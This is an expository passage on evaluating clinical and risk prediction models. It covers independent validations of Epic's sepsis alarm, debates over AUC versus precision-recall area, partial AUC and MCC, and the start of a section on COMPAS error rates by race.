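Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and patients who get antibiotics and fluids early survive more often. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems, whose electronic records cover about half of American patients, released an alarm meant to catch cases sooner. The Epic Sepsis Model gives every adult in hospital a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when the first independent validation appeared. The main dispute about suicide prediction is over how useful a good ranking is, but for the sepsis alarm even the quality of the ranking is unclear. Researchers have calculated AUCs from 0.47 to 0.87 for the same model at the same hospital.

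### The 2021 validation at Michigan

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (6.6 per cent), and the model's AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's internal documents gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

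The hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent, and missed 1,709 stays with sepsis. The rest of the confusion matrix follows by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

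Sensitivity is 33 per cent, the false positive rate is 17 per cent and PPV is 12 per cent. Clinicians would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The likelihood ratio is 33/17, or 1.9, about as low as that of OxSATS.

Doctors were already treating most of the 843 true positives. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so about one flag in 38 pointed to a case of sepsis that needed faster treatment. Fierce Healthcare quotes the researchers as writing that the model identifies "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". The 7 per cent is 183 divided by all 2,552 stays with sepsis, although the wording suggests a share of the missed patients.

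Hospital Pharmacy Europe misread the AUC in a similar way. It reported that the manufacturer had claimed to identify 76 to 83 per cent of sepsis cases and that the true figure was 63 per cent. Those figures are AUCs, and the alarm identified only 33 per cent of cases.

Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. Its spokesperson also said that the threshold was relatively low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false positives. This is a fair point about PPV, but the choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which covers every threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed even more cases than the two-thirds that the model already missed.

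Singh gave a better explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts.

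### Scores from after treatment had begun

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9 per cent of them with sepsis. In 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The team calculated the AUC three times, using the highest score each patient had received before a cut-off and moving the cut-off earlier each time.

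| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, PPV roughly equals the prevalence, so flagging patients at random would have worked as well. The rounded rates imply roughly 15,000 false positives in every row, while the true positives fall from about 3,000 to 1,400 and then to 750. The earlier cut-offs mostly remove correct alerts about patients whom staff had already begun to treat.

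The original model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent skill may come from the doctors. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) says in its headline that the tool "may be cribbing" from them. Epic's AUC fell from 0.62 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.47 before treatment, but copying probably explains only part of that drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Earlier scores rest on less data, which alone could account for about 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop, so the other 0.06 is better evidence of copying.

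### One score per stay or one every 15 minutes

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To make the sites comparable, the team set each site's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60 per cent per visit.

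| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC per score, next 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Alerts per true alert, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The revised model is clearly better than the original, whose AUCs in the same study were between 0.65 and 0.84. It had a higher AUC at every site. Epic's own figures for the revised model, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones this time. When the team counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the revised model's AUCs fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

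One exclusion makes the alarm look more sensitive than it is. The new version cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the team left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. The alarm could not have warned anyone about them, so its 60 per cent sensitivity there means it detected about 42 per cent of all cases.

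The lower rows of the table are calculated per score rather than per visit, and a three-day stay contains nearly 300 scores. The per-visit analysis uses only each patient's highest score before sepsis or discharge, and the outcome is sepsis at any time during the visit. The per-score analysis uses every score, and the outcome is sepsis beginning within the next four hours. Its AUC is 0.03 to 0.07 lower, and its PPV falls to between 2 and 4 per cent because few four-hour periods contain the start of a case. A similar change of unit probably explains why Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports 109 patients to evaluate per case for the original model, while Singh reports eight.

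Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the new version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC per stay was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. They then evaluated the stays hour by hour, checking whether each patient's highest score from the previous two hours predicted sepsis within the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

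Taking each patient's highest score can inflate the AUC even if the scores are pure noise. Suppose one patient has n independent random scores and another has m. Each of the n + m scores is equally likely to be the largest, so the first patient has the higher maximum with probability n/(n + m). For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which is up to 32 scores. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, or about 19 scores. With random scores, a patient with 32 scores would rank above a patient with 19 with probability 32/51, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.63. Real scores for one patient are strongly correlated, which weakens the effect, and the effect reverses when patients without sepsis stay long enough to have more scores. Still, the AUC depends partly on how long a period the evaluator uses for each group.

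The hour-by-hour method used by Tuttle and colleagues is also stricter than the four-system study's, because it compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. The four-system study appears to pool scores from all hours, which raises a model's AUC if it scores people higher on arrival, when most sepsis begins. This difference in method probably explains part of the gap between their 0.62 and the 0.75 to 0.86 in the table, and the lack of local retraining may explain more of it.

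### What the alarms cost the staff

At Michigan, the revised model's rates imply about 6,100 flagged visits in four months. That is roughly 50 a day, of which about seven involve sepsis. These figures count only the first alert in each visit, and a patient whose score stays high can set off many more.

Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alarm, and the muting that follows can suppress a later alert that would have come at the right time.

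A false alarm for sepsis does less harm than an involuntary psychiatric hold, but Kamran and colleagues mention that it can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, take attention from sicker patients, and cause "alert fatigue", in which staff start to ignore alarms. The evidence that the alarm helps patients is weak. One before-and-after study of the original model found 44 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis. But it identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have added milder cases to the later group. Another study found that patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

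### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test establishes whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a set of rules to the medical record. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model silently at nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They compared its scores for 198,494 visits with the results of applying three sets of rules.

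| Definition | Main use | Prevalence | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The patients and the scores are the same in each row. The team had trained the model on Sepsis-3, yet its AUC was highest under SEP-1. Timing may be one reason. A later onset leaves more hours for abnormal results to build up before the last score that counts, but three definitions are too few to show this. The PPVs, each at a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity, follow a different order. SEP-1 has a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, mainly because fewer than half as many cases meet its definition.

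The rules also make the outcome depend on whether doctors suspected infection. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as infected only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treats therefore counts as a negative, and an alarm that correctly flagged that patient would be counted as a false positive. Removing late scores cannot fix this, because treatment is part of how the outcome is defined.

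Dutta and colleagues repeated the Michigan test of early scores and concluded that the revised model lost no significant performance. This holds for Sepsis-3 when only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture are used, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with only the scores from before the first lactate test. A second measure, which tends to rise with prevalence, rose in the lactate analysis. That analysis may therefore have covered a smaller and sicker group of patients, which may explain the drop in AUC as much as the timing does.

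### Easy patients raise the AUC

For Sepsis-3 within eight hours of a score, Dutta and colleagues also found AUCs of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency departments see people with sprained ankles as well as people with failing organs, and a model can easily tell them apart. Patients in intensive care are harder to tell apart because nearly all of them have abnormal blood results and a high risk.

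In the worked example, the model orders about 1.76 million of 1.96 million pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.90. Suppose the hospital also scores 10,000 easy patients with minor injuries, none of whom develops sepsis and all of whom score below every patient who does. They add two million correctly ordered pairs and raise the AUC to 0.95. The model still flags the same 1,120 people, and 980 of those flags are still wrong.

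Similarly, in the Boston data the AUC per visit was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who had 74 per cent of the sepsis cases. About 70 per cent of the patients without sepsis had gone home from the emergency department, and most of them would have been easy to rank below the sepsis cases. A hospital considering an alarm for its wards should look at the AUC for admitted patients, because the overall figure mostly measures how well the model separates sepsis cases from patients who went home.

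Stern (2021) gives the general reason in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*. A risk model's AUC in a population is directly related to how widely the risks are spread, so Stern suggests reading it as a measure of dispersion. The original Epic model fits this pattern. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The revised model likewise had its two lowest AUCs at Michigan and Oregon, the specialist centres with the highest prevalence.

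### How far AUC varies between hospitals

The AUCs of other medical models also vary between settings. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 469 models that researchers had tested on outside data at least once. The AUC of the same model typically had a standard deviation of about 0.05 between settings. A model with an average AUC of 0.7 could therefore have an AUC anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 at the next hospital. More validations elsewhere would not narrow that range, because hospitals differ in their patients, standards of care and record-keeping. Van Leeuwen and colleagues recommend testing a model where it will be used and updating it if necessary.

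By that standard, the 2021 result was unusually bad. Ordinary variation around a developer's AUC of 0.80 would give a range of 0.70 to 0.90, and Michigan got 0.63. Differences between hospitals probably do not fully explain that, which fits Singh's view that the two sides were measuring different things.

*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* shows how an average can hide this variation. Its meta-analysis of 34 reports on many different models gives a pooled AUC of 0.913. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.887 to 0.933, describes only that average. A hospital choosing an alarm needs the prediction interval, which gives the range to expect in a new setting, but at 0.660 to 0.983 it is too wide to be much help.

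### Why "good above 0.8" has no basis in decisions

Researchers commonly call an AUC acceptable above 0.7, good above 0.8 and excellent above 0.9. An AUC above 0.8 does not in itself make treatment worthwhile, because the AUC does not account for the threshold in use or the harm of each error. In the four-system study, MetroHealth's AUC of 0.92 would count as excellent and Oregon's 0.85 only as good, yet a larger share of Oregon's flags were correct.

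The labels can also distort what researchers publish. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, collected 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers. They counted the values in steps of 0.01, compared the counts with a smooth curve, and found too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below. Nothing about patients or diseases would make 0.80 more common than 0.79, so some researchers must be reworking their analyses until they pass a round number, or leaving out the results that don't. The abstracts alone are not enough to tell which of the two is more common, or which papers are affected.

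White and colleagues list ways to push an AUC above a threshold, including choosing among datasets, changing the outcome variable, and using blood tests taken after the outcome as predictors. Honest evaluators of sepsis alarms face similar choices about patients, definitions and timing, and can often defend more than one option. At Michigan, the revised model has an AUC of 0.75 per score and 0.82 per visit, so changing only the unit changes whether it counts as "good".

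## The proposal to replace AUC with the area under the precision–recall curve

A suicide model or a sepsis alarm can have a high AUC even though most of its flags are wrong. Many machine learning researchers conclude that AUC is too optimistic for rare outcomes and should be replaced by the area under the precision–recall curve. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), for example, calls AUC deceptive under severe imbalance, because many false positives can still amount to a low false positive rate. The worked example confirmed this arithmetic, but it does not establish that the precision–recall area is a better way to choose between models.

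### How the precision–recall area works

The precision–recall curve plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. The usual way to calculate the area under it is to go down the ranking from the top, work out the PPV at each positive, and average the results. Software libraries call this average precision. A perfect ranking scores 1, as it does on AUC, but a random ranking scores roughly the prevalence instead of 0.5.

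If the scores in the worked example follow the normal distributions assumed earlier, the model's precision–recall area is about 0.30. This is much lower than its AUC of 0.90, but random scores would get a precision–recall area of only 0.02. If half of the 10,000 people were positives, the model's precision–recall area would be about 0.90, and its AUC would not change.

### Where the claim came from

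Davis and Goadrich (2006), the usual source for the claim, wrote in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that ROC curves "can present an overly optimistic view" when one class is much larger than the other. They illustrated this with two algorithms for detecting cancer. The algorithms' ROC curves looked similar and close to ideal, but the precision–recall curves showed that one algorithm was clearly better and that both had a lot of room for improvement. Because negatives greatly outnumbered positives, a large change in the number of false positives barely changed the false positive rate.

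Their theorems give the claim less support. On a given dataset, each point on one of a model's curves corresponds to a point on the other, as long as sensitivity is above zero. One model's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their precision–recall curves. The two areas can therefore rank two models differently only when the models' curves cross.

Davis and Goadrich constructed such a case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first model ranked over half of the positives very high, and had an AUC of 0.813 and a precision–recall area of 0.514. The second had an AUC of 0.875 and a precision–recall area of 0.038. Anyone with time to check only a dozen cases would want the first model. The second must do better further down the ranking, because its AUC is higher.

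Saito and Rehmsmeier made the case at greater length in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). They simulated scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and the ROC curves were the same in both settings. At one point on one of these curves, 500 true positives came with 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. PPV therefore fell from 76 to 24 per cent, which shows only that PPV depends on prevalence.

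A better argument comes from two of their simulated models, which both have an AUC of 0.8. In the first, the positives' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the negatives' scores bunch near 0, so almost everyone with the highest scores is a positive. In the second, the positives' scores bunch near 1 but the negatives' are spread evenly, so many negatives also get high scores. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe the first model as having good "early retrieval" and the second as having poor early retrieval. The two models' score distributions imply the following numbers of false positives among 10,000 negatives.

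| Positives found, out of 1,000 | False positives, good early retrieval | False positives, poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 260 |
| 500 | 625 | 1,591 |
| 900 | 6,561 | 4,377 |

The area under the precision–recall curve is about 0.51 for the first model and 0.23 for the second, which strongly favours the first. That is the right choice for someone who wants a short list of likely positives. But the curves cross at a sensitivity of about 72 per cent, and the second model is better for someone who has to find 90 per cent of the positives, because it reaches that sensitivity with about 2,200 fewer false positives.

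Saito and Rehmsmeier also re-tested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which code for small regulatory molecules. On a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but a precision–recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and a precision–recall area of 0.106. It could find a quarter of the genes with a PPV of about 25 per cent, while the other programs had PPVs close to chance. A biologist who must confirm each candidate in a laboratory would probably do better with MiRFinder, but would have chosen RNAmicro on AUC alone.

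Later work often turns these examples into a general rule. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for classifying imbalanced data, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier as having shown that the precision–recall area is more informative in highly imbalanced settings. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compares methods for guessing missing connections in a network. It finds that the two areas rank the methods significantly differently on imbalanced data, and it recommends the precision–recall area, but a difference in rankings doesn't show which measure is right.

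### The weight on each false positive

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule. They prove that both areas are averages of the false positive rate, with different weights:

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

Precision–recall area = 1 − P(y = 0) × E[FPR(t) / P(f(x) > t)]

Here f(x) is the score model f gives a person with characteristics x, and y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. P(y = 0) is the share of people who are negatives, or one minus the prevalence. The threshold t is set to each positive's score in turn, and E is the average over all positives. FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and P(f(x) > t) is the share of all people, positive or negative, whom the model flags at that threshold.

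The first formula restates the pairwise definition of AUC. With the threshold at a positive's score, the false positive rate is the share of negatives who rank above that positive, and one minus this rate is the share who rank below. In the second formula, P(y = 0) × FPR(t) is false positives as a share of everyone. Dividing this by the share of people flagged gives the share of flags that are wrong, and one minus that is the PPV.

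The only difference between the two measures that depends on the model is that the area under the precision–recall curve divides by the share of people flagged. A false positive that ranks above a positive therefore gets 50 times as much weight at a threshold that flags 1 per cent of people as at one that flags 50 per cent.

Ten people are enough to see the effect. Suppose a model ranks two positives (P) and eight negatives (N) in this order, highest score first:

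N P N N N P N N N N

The upper positive has one of the eight negatives above it and the lower positive has four. The false positive rates at these two positives are 1/8 and 4/8, which average 0.3125, so the AUC is 0.6875. The model has flagged 2/10 of people at the upper positive and 6/10 at the lower. Dividing the false positive rates by these shares gives 0.625 and 0.833, which average 0.729. Multiplying this average by 0.8, the share of negatives, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.417, which is also the average of the two PPVs, 1/2 and 2/6.

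In two places, a negative ranks immediately above a positive. McDermott and colleagues call each such pair a mistake and ask how much swapping the negative and the positive improves each measure.

| Ranking | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original: N P N N N P N N N N | 0.6875 | 0.417 |
| Upper pair corrected: P N N N N P N N N N | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| Lower pair corrected: N P N N P N N N N N | 0.75 | 0.45 |

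Either correction puts one more of the 16 positive-negative pairs in the right order, so AUC rises by 1/16. The upper correction raises average precision by 0.25 and the lower by 0.033. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, every correction of an adjacent pair raises AUC by the same amount but raises the precision–recall area more the higher the pair is ranked.

They conclude that the choice between the two measures should depend on which mistakes matter most, rather than on class imbalance. This is persuasive, although prevalence does affect how much extra weight the precision–recall area gives to the top of the ranking. In the worked example, the highest-scoring fifth of the positives contributes nearly half of the precision–recall area, but with 5,000 positives it would contribute only slightly more than a fifth.

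McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when nobody yet knows how a model will be used, because it weights every correction equally. But equal weighting is also a choice, and when positives are rare, many corrections are among people whose scores are so low that no hospital or agency would ever flag them. McDermott and colleagues also recommend AUC when missing a positive is very costly, as in early cancer screening, because the important corrections are then at low scores. AUC does better in that case than the precision–recall area, but it doesn't favour low scores either.

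### Groups with different prevalence

The extra weight at the top can also favour one group of people over another. If an outcome is more common in one group, a good model gives its members more of the high scores, so corrections within that group tend to raise the precision–recall area most. McDermott and colleagues prove that in the extreme case where a model is perfectly calibrated for one group and the prevalence in that group approaches zero, the correction that raises the area most will almost certainly be between two members of the other group.

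They tested the effect on two simulated groups with prevalences of 5 and 1 per cent, starting from an overall AUC of about 0.85. They used either AUC or the area under the precision–recall curve to choose changes to the ranking. In one test they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake raised the chosen measure most. In another they repeatedly made 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the best result. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups by similar amounts. Choosing by the precision–recall area mainly helped the 5 per cent group, and in the second test the AUC within the 1 per cent group fell.

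However, the simulated groups were very small. The first test had 200 people per group and the second had 100, so the low-prevalence group would have had about two positives in the first and one in the second. Repeating each test on 20 datasets reduces the noise, but real developers rarely choose models on so few cases.

The results on real data were mixed. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets about income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether models with a higher overall precision–recall area tended to rank people better in the higher-prevalence group than in the other, and whether this tendency was stronger than for overall AUC. They found no consistent pattern when the two groups had similar prevalence. When prevalence differed more, the precision–recall area favoured the higher-prevalence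 group more than AUC did.

Across the eight combinations of dataset and characteristic, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the gap in prevalence. The correlation is strong but rests on only eight points, and the effects were mild. None of the real datasets came close to the fivefold difference in the simulation. The tendency is real, but it is unclear how often it would change a developer's choice of model. Choosing by AUC doesn't guarantee fairness either, since a model can have similar AUCs in two groups but very different error rates.

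McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers using a language model, and found 424 that said the precision–recall area was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim, so about 71 per cent had no proper support for it. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision–recall curve but never said that the area under it should replace AUC. The distinction matters because the curve shows every trade-off between PPV and sensitivity, while the area reduces them to one number.

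### Comparing results between datasets

Richardson and colleagues disagree with researchers who say that imbalance inflates AUC. They argue that the precision–recall area is the measure that changes with the dataset. In their simulations, AUC stayed constant when only the prevalence changed. They tried to remove the effect of prevalence from the precision–recall area by subtracting the score of a random ranking, dividing by that score, or rescaling the area so that a random ranking scores 0. None of these worked, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each model's curve. Precision–recall areas of 0.30 at one hospital and 0.40 at another therefore can't show which hospital has the better model.

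The effect of adding negatives on each measure depends on which negatives are added. Duplicating every negative in the ranking of ten people leaves AUC unchanged but lowers average precision from 0.417 to 0.267. Adding easy negatives at the bottom raises AUC, as in the sepsis example, but leaves average precision at 0.417. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on antibodies. This is an advantage of the precision–recall area, because a developer can't improve it by adding easy negatives, such as patients with sprained ankles, to the test data.

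The antibody data also show that a small difference in AUC does not always result from imbalance. The task was to predict which parts of an antibody bind to its target. A modern model had an AUC of 0.89 and a simple baseline had 0.87, while their precision–recall areas were 0.74 and 0.65. Resampling the negatives to match the number of positives did not change the AUCs. The modern model's advantage was mostly at the top of the ranking, which AUC gives no extra weight.

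Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC as a measure of ranking alone. They object that the area under the precision–recall curve has no clear interpretation, and that it mixes ranking with usefulness by giving no direct credit for true negatives. In medicine, sparing a healthy person an operation is a benefit, and they want any judgement of usefulness to count that benefit explicitly.

The first objection seems too strong. The area under the precision–recall curve is the average PPV when each positive's score is used in turn as the threshold, which is not much harder to explain than AUC. The second objection is better, because the share of people flagged determines the weight on each false positive, and no doctor or patient has agreed that this weight reflects the harm of a false alarm.

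### Partial AUC

Partial AUC also concentrates on the top of the ranking. It is the area under only part of the ROC curve, for instance up to a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Dividing that area by the width of the interval gives the average sensitivity within it. Saito and Rehmsmeier's two simulated models have the same full AUC, but this average is 45 per cent for the model with good early retrieval and 18 per cent for the one with poor early retrieval. Software often rescales the result so that a random ranking scores 0.5.

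Richardson and colleagues recommend partial AUC to people who care mainly about high scores, because it separates models that differ in that range and still doesn't depend on prevalence. In the antibody data, the modern model led the simple one by 0.07 on partial AUC, compared with 0.02 on the full AUC.

The difficulty is choosing the limit on the false-positive rate. Richardson and colleagues imagine a researcher who can test 100 antibodies out of 100,000, and suggest a limit of 10 per cent. If nearly all the candidates are negatives, that limit allows almost 10,000 false positives, about a hundred times as many as the researcher can test. A limit of 0.1 per cent would suit the researcher's capacity much better. They advise changing the limit only by factors of ten so that studies remain comparable, but even then a single convention can't suit every use.

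Van Calster and colleagues object that partial AUC has no basis in decision theory. Requiring at least 90 per cent sensitivity can lead to very different risk thresholds, depending on the prevalence and specificity, and so imply very different views about how many false positives are acceptable. A limit on the false positive rate has the same problem. In the worked example, the rate was 10 per cent at both prevalences, but the share of flags that were wrong differed greatly.

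### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Some researchers would replace AUC with a measure taken from one confusion matrix. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between flags and outcomes, with both coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP, FP, TN and FN are the counts of true and false positives and negatives. MCC is 1 if every prediction is right, about 0 if flags are unrelated to outcomes, and −1 if every prediction is wrong. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) prefer MCC because it is high only when sensitivity, specificity, PPV and negative predictive value are all high. One of their models, for patients with hepatitis C, had an AUC of 0.78 but a PPV near zero and an MCC of 0.135. A reader who saw only the MCC would have known that the model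 performed poorly.

They also complain that AUC includes the region of the ROC plot where sensitivity and specificity are both below 50 per cent. This is a weak argument. The region is a square of area 0.25 that lies entirely under the curve of any model that can reach 50 per cent sensitivity while flagging no more than half the negatives. It adds the same 0.25 to the AUC of each such model, so it can't affect a comparison between them.

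MCC depends heavily on prevalence. It is 0.27 in the worked example, but 0.61 with 5,000 positives and the same sensitivity and specificity. Chicco and Jurman acknowledge this and show that, for any fixed, imperfect sensitivity and specificity, MCC approaches zero as the outcome becomes extremely rare. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) notes that this dependence hinders comparisons between datasets. Yet *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, promotes MCC for imbalanced data and lists PPV, negative predictive value, accuracy and the F1 score, but not MCC, as measures that depend on prevalence.

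MCC also requires a threshold. Chicco and Jurman use 0.5 by convention, but a calibrated model of a rare event may give nobody a risk that high. It would then flag no one, and the formula for MCC would divide zero by zero. An evaluator can choose a lower threshold, but must justify it on grounds other than MCC. Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC when positives and negatives are equally important, which is seldom true of suicide or sepsis. Van Calster and colleagues add that MCC is hard to interpret and improper, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with the right ones.

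Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, reports that errors in the recorded outcomes affect almost every measure, including sensitivity and specificity. Such errors can make the apparent MCC much too high or too low. In his simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss could get a fairly high MCC. The three definitions of sepsis give some idea of how uncertain recorded outcomes can be in practice.

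*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) disagrees with Chicco and Jurman, and cites earlier research in which AUC distinguished between models better than MCC did on both balanced and imbalanced data. That is a reason to use AUC for comparing rankings, but AUC doesn't help a hospital that has already chosen a threshold work out how many of its flags will be correct.

### When the top of the ranking matters most

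The precision–recall area is a reasonable way to choose between models when each check is expensive, only the highest-scoring cases will be checked, and missing the others does little harm. McDermott and colleagues give the example of choosing molecules for costly drug experiments, and the search for microRNA genes is similar. Developers should compare all the models on the same dataset, with a realistic share of positives. If the cases are people from groups with different prevalence, developers should also check how well the model ranks people within each group.

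It is often more direct to count the positives among the people an agency would check. If it can check 500 of the 10,000 people in the worked example, the 500 with the highest scores would include about 105 positives under the normal assumption. That is a PPV of 21 per cent and a little over half of all positives. Choosing 500 people at random would find ten. The agency cannot get these figures from a precision–recall area of 0.30, because the area averages over thresholds that the agency will never use.

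The area under the precision–recall curve depends mostly on the top of the ranking, which is the wrong emphasis if the main danger is missing someone. Moving a patient with sepsis from 3,000th place to 1,000th hardly changes the area, but if the hospital flags the 1,120 people ranked highest, that patient will now get an alert.

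## COMPAS and error rates that differ by race at similar AUC

American courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is the best-known model with similar AUCs but very different error rates in two groups. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, which Northpointe, the company that developed it, denied. Both sides used accurate figures from the same kind of confusion matrix, but ProPublica normalised them by outcome and Northpointe by prediction.

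### The Broward County data

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica reported that the scores derive from 137 questions and that the company, Northpointe, does not disclose the calculation. Northpointe now trades as equivant, and its *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of the questions concern a person's needs and are not used to predict risk.

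Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found errors in 3.75 per cent. They counted a defendant as a reoffender after a new arrest within two years, the period given in Northpointe's guide, but ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They flagged any medium or high score, which meant 5 or above.

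| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 |
| True negatives | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Prevalence of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| By outcome: sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| By outcome: false positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| By prediction: PPV | 63% | 59% |
| By prediction: negative predictive value | 65% | 71% |
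| AUC, ProPublica | 0.623 | 0.625 |
| AUC, Northpointe's own study | 0.67 | 0.69 |

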